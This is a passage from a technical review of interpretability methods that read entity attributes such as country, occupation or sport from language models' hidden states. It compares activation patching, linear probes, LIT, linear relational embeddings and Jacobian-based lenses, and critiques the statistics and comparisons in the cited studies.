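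The formula assumes that the $L$ differences are independent, which they aren't. Neighbouring layers hold similar states, and all layers are tested on the same facts. If the 28 layers carried only as much information as seven independent ones, every $t$ would halve. The six patching wins, now at least 12.4, would still be significant at 6.2 or more. The probe's one win would fall from 5.25 to about 2.6 and no longer count as significant.

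A bigger problem is that the test uses layers as its sample, so it can't show whether the result would hold for other facts, however many layers are added. If a relation contains only eight fruits, a single fruit changes accuracy by 12.5 points, even when the p-value is very small.

The appendix also contains small errors, though none would change which method scores higher in any row. It describes the test as covering a 40-layer model, but GPT-J has 28 layers, and the published statistics fit GPT-J. For athletes' sports, for example, $t = -2.02$ and $p = 0.054$ match 27 or 28 layers, whereas 40 layers would give a p-value of 0.050. The 13-billion-parameter models elsewhere in the same study do have 40 layers, so the phrase is probably a leftover. The appendix figures for object superclass, 68.9% against 55.7%, differ slightly from the main table, and the $t$ for constellations has the wrong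 sign.

### LatentQA and a probe row from another model

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, which they revised in 2026, took six of the relations to a newer model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their own method, Latent Interpretation Tuning or LIT, fine-tunes a copy of the model to answer questions about hidden states. The training set has 16,732 examples about goals, personas and the content of passages, and none of its questions concerns the six relations. They compare LIT with patching and with a linear probe:

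| Relation | Linear probe | Patching | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 17.7 | 24.3 | 86.9 |
| Country a food comes from | 5.1 | 36.2 | 68.9 |
| Athlete's position | 75.9 | 51.0 | 65.2 |
| Athlete's sport | 53.8 | 28.9 | 90.4 |
| Company behind a product | 58.9 | 28.0 | 71.5 |
| Star's constellation | 17.5 | 24.6 | 39.2 |

The probe column is identical to the GPT-J results. Pan and colleagues report that they took the linear-probing numbers from that earlier experiment, so they did not train a probe on Llama 3 for this table.

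The LatentQA table compares patching and the probe on different models. The probe's 38.2% average is its GPT-J result, while patching's 32.2% average comes from another model. On GPT-J, patching averaged 52.5% on the same six relations, which put it 14 points ahead of the probe rather than 6 points behind.

The two experiments differ in other ways too. The probe numbers average over all of GPT-J's layers and cover only facts that GPT-J answers correctly, while the other two columns average over the first 15 layers of Llama 3. The error margins also measure different things, because the probe's margins were standard deviations over layers in the original experiment, though the new table presents them as 99% confidence intervals.

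LIT scores an average of 32.2 points higher than the linear probe, but LIT was tested on Llama 3 and the probe on GPT-J. A probe on Llama 3 might score much higher or lower, so this lead isn't enough to show that a language model is better than a linear probe at answering such questions, as Pan and colleagues conclude, though they may well be right. LIT also leads patching by 38.2 points on the same model, but it receives the hidden states of every token in the passage, while patching receives only one.

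They left out the company CEO relation because several answers were out of date, and the commonsense relations partly because some passages had several possible answers. One passage for the colour of a watermelon's inside read "peaches, plums, and watermelons", and sewing can require needle and thread or a sewing machine. These reasons are sensible, but the exclusions remove four of patching's six wins. Later work uses the six remaining relations. On GPT-J, patching won two of these and roughly tied on the other four.

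The remaining data also contain some noise. Li and colleagues print one passage from the food relation in which a battalion "conceded Pho Lai to the VPA". The expected answer is Vietnam, apparently because the search for passages about the noodle soup pho matched part of the place name.

### Patching on Llama 3.1 and Ministral

Li and colleagues ran patching on Ministral 8B as well as Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares their any-layer scores, averaged over source layers 1 to 15, with the scores for patching only from source layer 15 into the first target layer.

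| Relation | Llama 3.1, any layer | Llama 3.1, one pair | Ministral, any layer | Ministral, one pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 31 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| Country a food comes from | 21 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Athlete's position | 41 | 11 | 22 | 5 |
| Athlete's sport | 73 | 22 | 61 | 17 |
| Company behind a product | 32 | 14 | 47 | 17 |
| Star's constellation | 28 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| Average | 38 | 12 | 27 | 9 |

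The any-layer averages of 38% and 27% are well below GPT-J's 52.5%, but the scores cover different sets of facts. GPT-J's score covers only facts that it states correctly in text. Llama 3.1 answered 64% of its questions correctly in text, so its set evidently included many facts that it had not learned or did not state within 20 tokens.

Differences between studies of nearly the same model are harder to explain. For athletes' sports, patching scored 28.9% on Llama 3 in the LatentQA table and 73% on Llama 3.1 here. For athletes' positions, it scored 51% on Llama 3 and 41% on Llama 3.1. Pan and colleagues do not say how they chose the target layer, so the scoring rule may explain part of the difference, but a stricter rule alone would not make one score much lower and the other higher.

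Li and colleagues also got different results from their own code. When they ran the jobs in sequence instead of in parallel on separate processors, the any-layer average for Llama 3.1 rose from 38% to 49%. They attribute this to non-determinism, but that explanation seems incomplete because scores rose for all six relations, by between 6 and 14 points. The sports relation has more than 1,000 examples, so chance alone should move its score by a point or two, but it rose by 13. Something systematic probably differed between the two runs. Until the cause is known, a ten-point gap between patching and another method is hard to interpret.

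### Separating the scoring rule from the source layer

The drop from 38% to 12% on Llama 3.1 looks like a measure of how much any-layer scoring inflates the results. (Another table in the same study gives 10% for what appears to be the same pair of layers.) But more than one thing changed between the two scores, and it helps to write them out. Let $s_i(\ell, \ell^*)$ be 1 if patching from source layer $\ell$ into target layer $\ell^*$ produces the right object for fact $i$, and 0 otherwise. For one source layer and $N$ facts, the any-layer score is

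$$A_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \max_{\ell^*} s_i(\ell, \ell^*)$$

and the score of the best fixed target layer is

$$F_\ell = \max_{\ell^*} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} s_i(\ell, \ell^*)$$

$A_\ell$ and $F_\ell$ differ only in whether the maximum over target layers is taken separately for each fact ($A_\ell$) or once for all facts ($F_\ell$). $A_\ell$ is therefore never lower than $F_\ell$, and the two are equal only if one target layer succeeds on every fact that any layer gets right.

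Now let $\bar{A}$ be the average of $A_\ell$ over source layers 1 to 15, and $P$ the score of the single pair. The whole drop splits into three parts:

$$\bar{A} - P = (\bar{A} - A_{15}) + (A_{15} - F_{15}) + (F_{15} - P)$$

The first bracket is the effect of using source layer 15 instead of the average layer, the second is the inflation due to the scoring rule, and the third is the loss from picking a poor target layer. Li and colleagues report only $\bar{A}$ and $P$, so the size of each bracket is unknown, although other results in the study give some indication.

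The source layer is probably not the main problem. On Llama 3.1, LIT averages 64% over layers 1 to 15 and 61% at layer 15 alone, and on Ministral it does slightly better at layer 15. The states at that layer therefore still contain the necessary information. However, LIT has the advantages of having used layer 15 in training and of reading every token. Li and colleagues also tested a reader with only the first of these advantages. They trained a small model to reconstruct the passage from one token's layer-15 vector, then gave Llama 3.1 the question in text, with the imperfect reconstruction in place of the original passage. This reached about 30%, roughly three times as much as patching from the same layer with the single pair.

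The target layer they chose does look poor. Hussein and colleagues recommend starting with the same layer for source and target, but this patch went from layer 15 to the first layer. The failures also suggest that the layer was a poor choice. For a passage about New Zealand's fifty-cent coin, a question about the official currency produced the dirham of the United Arab Emirates when patching used the single pair. Other wordings produced the Philippine peso and the Dominican peso. The prompt led the model to name a currency, but nothing about New Zealand seems to have survived the transfer. LIT, reading layer 15 of the same passage, mentioned New Zealand under every neutral wording, though it sometimes gave the currency as the fifty-cent coin.

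Li and colleagues tested the scoring rule directly, without using hidden states. They invented 72 people, shuffled their attributes so that names gave no clue, and asked an ordinary Llama model about each person 32 times with different random seeds. They counted the model as correct if any of the 32 replies contained the right answer. It scored 19% on both favourite sports and favourite board games, compared with 3% and 0% for a single text prompt in their main results. Patching with any-layer scoring had reached 24% and 27% on these attributes, so repeated guessing could account for most of its apparent success.

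The inflation is much smaller than independent guesses would produce. A 3% chance per try would add up to 62% over 32 independent tries, but the observed 19% is about what seven would give, presumably because the model tends to repeat itself. The inflation also depends heavily on the attribute. The rate stayed at 0% for favourite foods and drinks, which have so many possible answers that a lucky hit is unlikely.

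Repeated guessing cannot explain patching's 47.8% on company CEOs in the GPT-J results, because a model does not name the right executive by chance. The probe scored only 5.0% on the same relation, largely because the right name was rarely on its list. Guessing could explain much of patching's 91.9% on substance phase, since any continuation that mentions solids, liquids and gases counts as correct whatever the substance. The same goes for fruit colours. The scoring rule should also have raised patching's score on athletes' sports and positions, but the probe still matched or slightly beat it. Those results are stronger evidence for the probe than the reported "no significant difference" suggests, at least for averages over layers.

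### A probe and patching on one model

Li and colleagues also compared the two methods on one newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on texts about 200 invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports. Each attribute had at most ten different values. They then trained a logistic probe on layer-15 states for 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40. For patching, they inserted the states into a second copy of the model, which had been trained on texts about only some of these people.

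| Attribute | Probe | Patching |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 18 | 18 |
| Favourite food | 38 | 35 |
| Favourite drink | 30 | 33 |
| Favourite music | 20 | 47 |
| Favourite sport | 25 | 34 |
| Favourite board game | 20 | 43 |
| Average | 25 | 35 |

At least in its design, this comparison is close to the one recommended on theoretical grounds. Each value has at least 16 training people on average, so the label list should rarely limit accuracy, and both methods are tested on the same facts in the same model. Patching scores ten points higher.

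But patching could again use any target layer, the attributes had ten or fewer possible answers, and the second model had learned those answers. When the states came from an ordinary Llama 3.1 that had never been trained on text about these people, patching averaged 37%. It did as well without the target model's knowledge as with it, so its score here can't measure that knowledge.

The probe's score is also a poor estimate of its potential. The fine-tuned model completed sentences about people's favourite sports correctly 97% of the time, while the probe got 25%. The facts may not be available in linear form at layer 15, at the end of a sentence that gives only the person's name. The probe may also have been undertrained, because Li and colleagues stopped its solver after five iterations on 4,096-dimensional inputs. With only 40 people in the test set, the standard error on each score is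 around seven points. A more informative rerun would train the probe to convergence and choose one pair of patching layers using the 160 training people, so that both methods used the same labels.

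## Linear readouts built from a few examples

A linear relational embedding (LRE) needs about eight labelled facts, whereas the probe in the comparison on invented people was trained on 160 labelled people. Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE on GPT-J with other linear methods that used either the same eight facts or no labelled facts. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on reading attributes when labels are scarce.

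### Turning derivatives into a readout

Take the relation between a city and its country. The model reads seven worked examples, such as "Johannesburg is part of South Africa", and then "Barcelona is part of". Let $s$ be the entity state for Barcelona and $o$ the final-layer state at the end of the prompt, which the model decodes into "Spain". If the rest of the prompt, $c$, stays fixed, everything the model does between the two states is a function:

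$$o = F(s, c)$$

$F$ includes many layers of attention and MLPs, so it is far from linear overall. Close to any one example $s_i$, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it:

$$F(s, c_i) \approx F(s_i, c_i) + J_i\,(s - s_i), \qquad J_i = \left.\frac{\partial F}{\partial s}\right|_{(s_i,\,c_i)}$$

$J_i$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one coordinate of the output changes when one coordinate of the entity state moves. Hernandez and colleagues compute this expansion at each of the eight examples, using the other seven as worked examples in the prompt, and average the results:

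$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_i \big[F(s_i, c_i) - J_i s_i\big]$$

The averages are good estimates if the model is close to linear across the relation's subjects and its deviations from linearity cancel out. To read a new city's country, the researcher computes $\beta W s + b$, passes the result through the model's final rescaling step and output matrix, and takes the highest-scoring token.

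The scale $\beta$ corrects a systematic error in the derivatives, which understate how much the output changes from one subject to another, by a factor of about 2.5 for athletes' sports and 4.2 for countries' capitals. Hernandez and colleagues chose $\beta = 2.25$ for GPT-J. Averaged over relations, the LRE agreed with the model's own answer 59% of the time with this correction and 43% without it ($\beta = 1$). At $\beta = 0$, the readout ignores the subject and always returns the same token, which matched the model's answer 17% of the time.

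Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, scale the offset as well, which makes the role of $\beta$ easier to see. Their version of the prediction is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_i \big[F(s_i, c_i) + \beta J_i\,(s - s_i)\big]$$

The first term is the same for every city, and only the second depends on Barcelona. If the second term is too small, the readout predicts the same country for almost every city.

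### Five linear methods on GPT-J

Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four alternatives:

- The logit lens decodes $s$ directly.
- Translation adds a constant vector to $s$, the average of $o - s$ over the eight examples.
- Linear regression fits an affine map from $s$ to $o$ on the same eight examples.
- The last alternative is an LRE applied to the subject's raw token vector, before any layer has processed it.

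They ran 24 trials per relation, each with a different random draw of eight examples, and tested only on facts that GPT-J answers correctly.

The LRE agreed with the model most often in all four categories of relation. The readout scored low on raw token vectors, which shows that it depends on what the early layers add to a name. Translation and the logit lens also scored low, so the matrix $W$ matters as well as the offset. The table averages the published LRE scores over the relations in each category.

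| Category | Relations | Average agreement | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 26 | 48% | company CEO, 6% | country's largest city, 92% |
| Commonsense | 8 | 64% | tool for a task, 29% | substance's phase, 87% |
| Linguistic | 6 | 78% | word's last letter, 57% | comparative of an adjective, 98% |
| Stereotypes | 6 | 83% | age associated with a job, 68% | gender associated with a job, 98% |

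Hernandez and colleagues report agreement above 60% for almost half the relations, but for only seven of the 26 factual ones. The high average for stereotypes is less impressive because several of those relations have only two possible answers.

The scores were 49% for occupation and 44% for a city's country. They may understate the method, because the team chose each relation's layer by how well an LRE-based edit to the state changed the model's answer. For a city's country, this led them to use layer 2, where the state has had little processing. Scores also vary with the choice of examples. For people's native languages, the mean was 65% with a standard deviation of 16 points across trials, and someone with only eight labels has just one set of examples to use.

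This experiment includes all twelve relations on which Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared patching with a probe. The LRE averages 54% on them, close to patching's 55.5% and well above the probe's 38%, and the LRE and patching each do better on six relations. The near-tie is only approximate because the two methods were scored differently; the LRE used one selected layer and was counted correct only if it ranked the right token first. The result is still strong for a method that uses eight facts and a single affine map.

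### Why eight derivatives beat eight labelled pairs

The LRE and the regression both build an affine map from $s$ to $o$ using the same eight examples, but the LRE gets much more information from each one. With 4,096 dimensions, an affine map has about 16.8 million unknown numbers. The regression's eight pairs of states supply 32,768 equations, while a single Jacobian in the LRE supplies nearly 16.8 million numbers, one for each entry of the matrix.

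The usual minimum-norm solution shows what the regression lacks. Its prediction for any new subject has the form

$$\hat{o}(s) = \bar{o} + \sum_{i=1}^{8} \alpha_i(s)\,(o_i - \bar{o})$$

where $\bar{o}$ is the average of the eight output states and the weights $\alpha_i$ depend on $s$. Every prediction is therefore a blend of the eight outputs it was fitted on. If none of the example cities is in Peru, the regression has to produce "Peru" for Lima from a mixture of other countries. It also ignores most of Lima's state, because eight examples differ from each other in at most seven directions. A derivative taken at Barcelona describes how the model's output would respond to a change in any direction, including the directions that distinguish Peruvian cities.

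A derivative is exact only very close to its example. The need for $\beta$ shows that the model's behaviour changes from one subject to the next, and adding examples doesn't remove the resulting error. In the original experiment, agreement levelled off for most relations after about five examples.

Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, inverted the LRE to build a classifier. They took the model's internal state for an object such as "France" and mapped it back through a low-rank inverse of $W$ to get a direction in the space of entity states. The classifier assigns a new city to the country whose direction has the largest dot product with the city's state. They estimated $W$ from 20 examples and the object states from half of each relation's data. They trained a support vector machine (SVM), another common linear classifier,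 on the same half.

Averaged over relations, the derivative-based classifier scored 81% on Llama 2 7B against 73% for the SVM, and 81% against 75% on GPT-J. When every fact counts equally, the gaps are much smaller, at 84.1% against 80.8% on Llama 2 and 80.3% against 79.8% on GPT-J, where the SVM did significantly better on one of the five random splits. Large relations dominate the second average, so the derivative's advantage must be concentrated in the small ones, where the SVM has the fewest examples. The comparison is a little unfair to the SVM, which had no offset and had its weights rescaled to unit length.

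When Chanin and colleagues estimated $W$ from the derivative at a single example, the classifier still reached 69% on Llama 2, provided the example's object differed from the target object. When the two objects were the same, it reached only 31%. The researchers could not explain the drop, but it suggests choosing examples with varied answers.

### Between training-free and supervised

An LRE uses labels mainly to specify the question. The worked examples in the prompt contain the right answers, but no optimizer adjusts $W$ to reproduce them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) found that derivatives taken on facts the model gets wrong work as well as those taken on facts it gets right, which would be strange for a supervised method.

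Because the LRE has no label list, it can reach 88% on countries' capitals, where the probe scored zero. It also works on hidden states from prompts that contain only the subject's name, so the wording of the relation is needed only to build the map. Hernandez and colleagues call this use of an LRE an attribute lens, and tried it on prompts that push the model towards false answers.

The true number of labels is higher than eight, though, because the grid search that picked a layer for each relation needed further facts to measure success on, and these count toward the total under Perez and colleagues' accounting. Like patching, the LRE draws on the model's upper layers, whose behaviour is built into $W$. It is also slower to build than a probe. In one comparison on two newer models, an LRE took about 30 minutes per relation for a single layer, while a trained linear probe took about 40 minutes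 for all layers.

### Company CEOs

No linear method in the experiment exceeded 6% on company CEOs at any layer, even though Hernandez and colleagues report that GPT-J correctly names the CEOs of 69 companies when asked. (The number is about 90 in an appendix, averaged over different prompts.) The scoring was also lenient, because only the first token had to match and more than a quarter of the CEOs in the dataset share a first token with someone else.

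Patching scored 47.8% on the same relation in the same model. Any-layer scoring is more lenient than scoring the LRE's single token from one layer, so the gap overstates the difference between the methods, but lucky guesses can't account for most of it. The most likely explanation is that the state at the end of a company's name identifies the company, and later layers look up the CEO in a way that no single affine map can reproduce. Patching keeps those layers intact, while the LRE replaces them with a linear approximation.

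This makes CEOs the clearest case in which a readout's failure is weak evidence about whether the model can get the fact from the state. The patching result shows that the state is enough to retrieve many of the names. The linear results alone might suggest that GPT-J doesn't connect companies with their CEOs until it is prompted about them, and that could still be partly true.

### Which relations are linear

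The LRE reads capitals well even though each subject has a different one, so having a different object for every subject is not the obstacle. Hernandez and colleagues noticed that the LRE does worst on relations whose answers are people or companies, and suggested that a model cannot encode such a large set of answers linearly at one layer. The results for fathers (7%) and mothers (14%) fit this explanation, since each relation has more than 960 possible answers.

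Merullo and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how often a subject and its object appear together in the training text. They counted these co-occurrences for 24 factual relations and measured how often an LRE-based edit could change the model's answer from one object to another. The correlation between edit success and the average co-occurrence count was 0.82. Edits usually succeeded more than 90% of the time once the average passed about 1,000 in OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in the smaller OLMo-1B. The pattern also held for early OLMo checkpoints, so frequency seems to matter more than training time.

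Both explanations predict success for capitals and failure for CEOs. Stars and their constellations help to separate the two explanations, because the dataset has only 31 constellations, but a star and its constellation appear together only about 21 times on average in OLMo's training text. OLMo-7B names the constellation correctly 84% of the time, yet edits succeed only 44% of the time. A linear readout can therefore work poorly for rare facts even when there are few possible answers. Rarity may also be why patching did so badly on constellations, which a shortage of labels couldn't explain.

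However, edit success is an easier test than reading the attribute. On GPT-J, an LRE that read a city's country correctly only 44% of the time could still edit it successfully 89% of the time. The frequency thresholds should therefore not be taken as the point at which a readout becomes accurate.

Rohweder and colleagues found a similar spread on a 2025 model, OLMo-3-7B, from 87.5% agreement on capitals to 7.5% on fathers. They could predict much of it from how prominent the answer is in the subject's state before any relation is mentioned, which they measured with a readout they call the entity lens. The number of possible answers explained part of the rest. Relations with few possible answers did better than predicted, while CEOs scored 26 points below the prediction. They also found that some high scores mean little, because the model's answer to where a person studied began with "University"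 for 54 of 91 people, and an LRE can often match that without distinguishing one university from another.

An LRE also may not isolate the relation it was built for. *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applies each relation's map to the subjects of all the others and finds that the maps extract broad properties that several relations share. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) studies a related task, classifying which relation a text expresses, and finds that a linear probe's accuracy also varies by relation, particularly with how specific the relation is and how connected its entities are.

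Whether a relation counts as linear also depends on the model and the test. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to reproduce a model's own answers to questions about sentences, such as their tense or language, using thousands of sentences per question. For the language question, the probe's F1 score was 0.98 on Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.62 on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. An LRE came close to the probe only on whether a statement is true. On the other questions, it missed linear structure that the probe found, although the LRE needed a different prompt, which may have hurt its performance.

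Asking the question in Spanish or Italian lowered the probe's score on Gemma by 12.5 points on average, while on Llama only Italian changed the score, by 6.7 points. For entities, Hernandez and colleagues saw little change when they reworded a relation in English. For example, three templates for occupation gave results between 41% and 46%.

A failed LRE therefore doesn't prove that the state lacks a linear encoding of the attribute. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained affine probes on many facts per relation, including occupation and birthplace. The probes mapped the entity state to the output-matrix row for the answer's first token, and each prediction was ranked against the whole vocabulary. On facts from a Wikipedia-based dataset that the models can recall, the right token ranked first 53 to 55% of the time at the best layer in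 three models. Always giving the most common answer scored 14 to 18%. Ravfogel and colleagues credit the larger training sets and a loss that ignores vector length for revealing structure that earlier work with a few examples had missed.

### How many labels a probe needs

Anyone choosing between a probe and a readout that needs few or no labels has to know how many labels the probe needs to outperform the readout. There seems to be no published learning curve that shows this for occupation, country or similar attributes.

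*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) is the closest work. It tests probes trained on between 2 and 1,024 examples for 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a person is an actor, whether a place is in Italy and whether an athlete plays basketball. But it compares probes only with other probes, some trained on sparse autoencoder features, and does not test projection or patching. Yes-or-no questions also need far fewer labeled examples. Eight balanced examples give a probe for actors four positive cases, while four cases for each of the dataset's 31 occupations would take 124 people, nearly all of the roughly 132 whose occupations GPT-J gives correctly.

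The existing results suggest that, for a large relation, a supervised probe probably overtakes an LRE somewhere between a few dozen and a few hundred labels. An LRE stops improving after about five examples, while a probe keeps improving. At eight labels, the LRE beats regression in every category. The SVM and the derivative-based classifier were almost level on GPT-J when every fact counted equally, and the relations that dominate that count supply up to a few hundred training facts each. The probe would overtake the LRE later, or never, for relations in which few subjects share an object.

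The shared dataset could support a proper test, but only for some attributes. GPT-J gives the correct country for too few cities to show how accuracy changes with the number of labelled examples, but it also gives the correct country for about 565 landmarks and the correct native language for about 720 people. Researchers could train a probe on 8, 16, 32 and so on up to several hundred of these examples, and test it on the same held-out facts as an LRE and a patching readout. To make the comparison fair, they would have to choose each method's layers using only the labels available at each training size.

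## What vocabulary projections show without labels

Projecting an entity state onto the vocabulary gives the same token ranking whatever the question, so studies of these readouts mostly use looser measures than accuracy, such as how many of the top tokens relate to the entity or how far down the ranking the right answer appears.

### Counting related words

The attributes rate is the share of a state's top 50 tokens that also appear in Wikipedia text about the subject. To build a word list for each subject, Geva and colleagues retrieved 100 Wikipedia paragraphs with a keyword search and kept those with the subject's exact name in the text or title. They then removed duplicates, very common words and tokens shorter than three characters. In the GPT-J experiment, the average subject had about 54 paragraphs and a list of 1,073 tokens.

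A random token from GPT-J's vocabulary would be on a given subject's list about 2% of the time, so the reported rate of nearly 50% is far above chance. But the lists are broad. GPT-J's top tokens for the quarterback Joe Montana include "football", "NFL" and "quarterback", but also "career", "National" and "Award", which fit thousands of other people. "Archives" ranks high for both the hockey player Mark Messier and the iPod Classic, so some top tokens have little to do with the subject. Scoring each subject's tokens against a different subject's list would show how much of the 50% comes from generic tokens.

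The specific answer to a question can rank much lower. Geva and colleagues looked at prompts where an attention layer wrote the model's answer into the last position. In the projection of the subject's state, that answer had an average rank of 999.5. This is in the top 2% of the vocabulary, and a few very poor ranks may have inflated the average, but anyone reading only the top 50 tokens could easily miss the answer.

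A high attributes rate is therefore good evidence that a state points to the subject's general area, such as hockey or music, but weak evidence about any one relation, because a person's state has the same attributes rate whether the question is about their father or their occupation.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens corrects the logit lens with the model's own derivatives, where the tuned lens uses a trained map. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* defines one matrix for each layer $\ell$:

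$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; i,\; j \ge i}{\text{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h_j^{L}}{\partial h_i^{\ell}}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at token $i$, and $h_j^{L}$ is the last-layer state at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a small change in the first would shift the second. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, averaged it over token positions in 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to a model's training data. To read a state $h$, they compute

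$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h)\big)$$

where "norm" is the model's final rescaling step. Unlike an LRE, the Jacobian lens has no offset and uses the same matrix for every question.

Averaging over later positions matters for entity states because a token can then score highly if the state makes it likelier at some later point in the text, even if it is an unlikely next word. For example, "composer" might come several words after "Busoni", so ranking it highly at "Busoni" would do little to reduce the loss of a lens trained on the next word.

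An appendix compares the Jacobian lens with the logit and tuned lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts that require an unspoken intermediate step, such as thinking of Mars on the way to answering "red". A step counts as recovered if its token appears among the top $k$ at any layer, and the comparison summarises results over a range of $k$. The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. It also beat both alternatives when its Jacobians were averaged over only ten prompts.

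The tuned lens came last. On the Mars prompt, its top token was already "red" more than a third of the way up the network, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. It recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, in which the next token was a full stop or a line break. When the researchers scored the lenses on predicting the model's next token, the order reversed, with the tuned lens best and the Jacobian lens worst. The next token is also often uninformative at the end of a name, so these results support the earlier expectation that the tuned lens would recover entity attributes poorly. The support is indirect, because the prompts test intermediate steps rather than attributes of named people and places. The comparison also includes no trained probe.

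In roughly the first third of the layers, the lens's readouts are noisy and mostly meaningless. It is unclear whether early states lack readable concepts or whether an averaged derivative is too crude to find them that far from the output. If GPT-J behaves the same way, the lens would fail in about the first nine layers, and patching beat the probe most consistently in early layers.

The lens also scores only single tokens, a limit that every vocabulary projection shares. The researchers extended it to about 12,700 common words. For each word, Claude wrote short passages that end just before the word would appear, and the researchers turned the average hidden state at those endings into a direction for the word. This version worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens. But it needs a fixed word list and examples for each word, which makes it close to a supervised probe with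 a very long label list.

The lens also misses most of what a model represents. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits hidden states into a large dictionary of separate features, and measured the share of features that the lens connects strongly to a few tokens. After they excluded features that merely produce the next word, this share peaked at about 15%. The figure doesn't measure how many facts the lens misses, because many of the remaining features handle syntax and bookkeeping, such as the loop variable in a piece of code or the first digit of a page range in a citation, rather than attributes like occupation.

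### The entity lens

Rohweder and colleagues adapted the Jacobian lens to facts about entities. Their entity lens takes its derivatives at the end of one neutral prompt, "{} is known for", with a name in place of the brackets. To read a country, they run the prompt on a set of other countries, calculate a derivative $J_i$ for each, and apply the average to the state $s_e$ of the country they want to read. There are two variants:

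$$\mathrm{NEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i\, s_e \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CEL}(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i J_i\,(s_e - s_i)$$

The contrastive variant, CEL, first subtracts the state $s_i$ of each reference entity. For Russia, this is meant to bring up "vodka" and "Kremlin" instead of "Europe", which also fits Spain and Italy. The noncontrastive variant, NEL, leaves the state unchanged. Neither variant uses a relation, a list of objects or any labelled fact, but the researcher has to know what type of entity the name refers to.

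Subtraction can also remove the answer. Rohweder and colleagues read the states of 61 French speakers, using either eight non-French or eight French people as references. With the contrastive variant, the median rank of "French" worsened from 47 with the non-French references to 665 with the French ones. With the noncontrastive variant, it stayed between 55 and 82 for every set of references they tried. For people who were not French, the contrastive variant worked best with the French references. The choice of good references therefore depends on the answer, which a researcher working without labels doesn't know.

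The main experiment uses OLMo-3-7B at a fixed layer about halfway through the network and covers the 28 relations in the shared dataset whose subjects are named entities. For 14 of these relations, Rohweder and colleagues report how often the correct object is among the lens's top five tokens. They also had the model generate 90 tokens after each of two neutral openings, such as "{} is best known for", and checked whether the correct object appeared. The table lists the percentages for nine of these relations, along with the LRE's agreement with the model on each.

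| Relation | Facts | Object in the lens's top five | Object in free text | LRE agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's country | 24 | 71 | 96 | 89 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 42 | 29 | 88 |
| Athlete's sport | 318 | 36 | 69 | 95 |
| Landmark's country | 836 | 30 | 56 | 80 |
| Person's occupation | 821 | 12 | 25 | 71 |
| Star's constellation | 361 | 6 | 48 | 47 |
| Country's currency | 30 | 3 | 20 | 40 |
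| Person's father | 942 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
| Person's university | 91 | 0 | 32 | 59 |

The entity lens does well on Barcelona's country and badly on Busoni's occupation. Across the 14 relations, its success rate has a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the object appears in free text. Text about a city nearly always mentions its country, but text about a person often describes what they did without naming their profession, and often doesn't mention their father.

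The lens and the LRE differ widely on several relations. The lens has a person's correct occupation in its top five 12% of the time, while an LRE applied to states from the same model returns the model's own answer 71% of the time. These figures are not strictly comparable, because they measure different things and because Rohweder and colleagues chose the LRE's layer and scale using the same facts they scored it on. However, those differences are unlikely to explain a 59-point gap.

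### Which lens predicts what an LRE can read

Rohweder and colleagues built the entity lens mainly to predict which relations an LRE would read well. They recorded the rank that the lens gives to the model's own answer, took the median rank for each relation, and correlated these medians with LRE agreement. They did the same with the logit lens and also tested the attributes rate as a predictor.

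| Model | Entity lens, contrastive | Entity lens, noncontrastive | Logit lens | Attributes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 | −0.40 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.10 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | −0.22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 | 0.00 |

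The entity lens predicts more consistently than the plain logit lens, with a clearly positive correlation on all seven models. The plain logit lens scores higher on GPT-J and Qwen3 8B and about the same on Mistral, but with at most 28 relations per model, its lead on GPT-J is far too small to mean anything, and its lead on Qwen could also be chance. Still, the results don't support the idea that a derivative-based correction always helps. No difference between the two variants of the entity lens is statistically significant.

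The attributes rate fails at this task. Its correlations are near zero or negative, as expected of a measure that ignores the relation. For example, a state can contain many words about hockey but no sign of where the player was born.

The entity lens is also sensitive to its supposedly neutral prompt. On Qwen3 8B, the wording used for OLMo gave a correlation of only 0.34, so Rohweder and colleagues looked for a fix. They noticed that states at the very start of a text have unusually large values and put a line break before the name, which raised the correlation to 0.66. "Facts about {}:" gave 0.67 and the bare name 0.25. They had a good reason for the line break and applied it to four of the seven models, but they needed LRE results, which depend on labelled facts, to find out that the first correlation was low.

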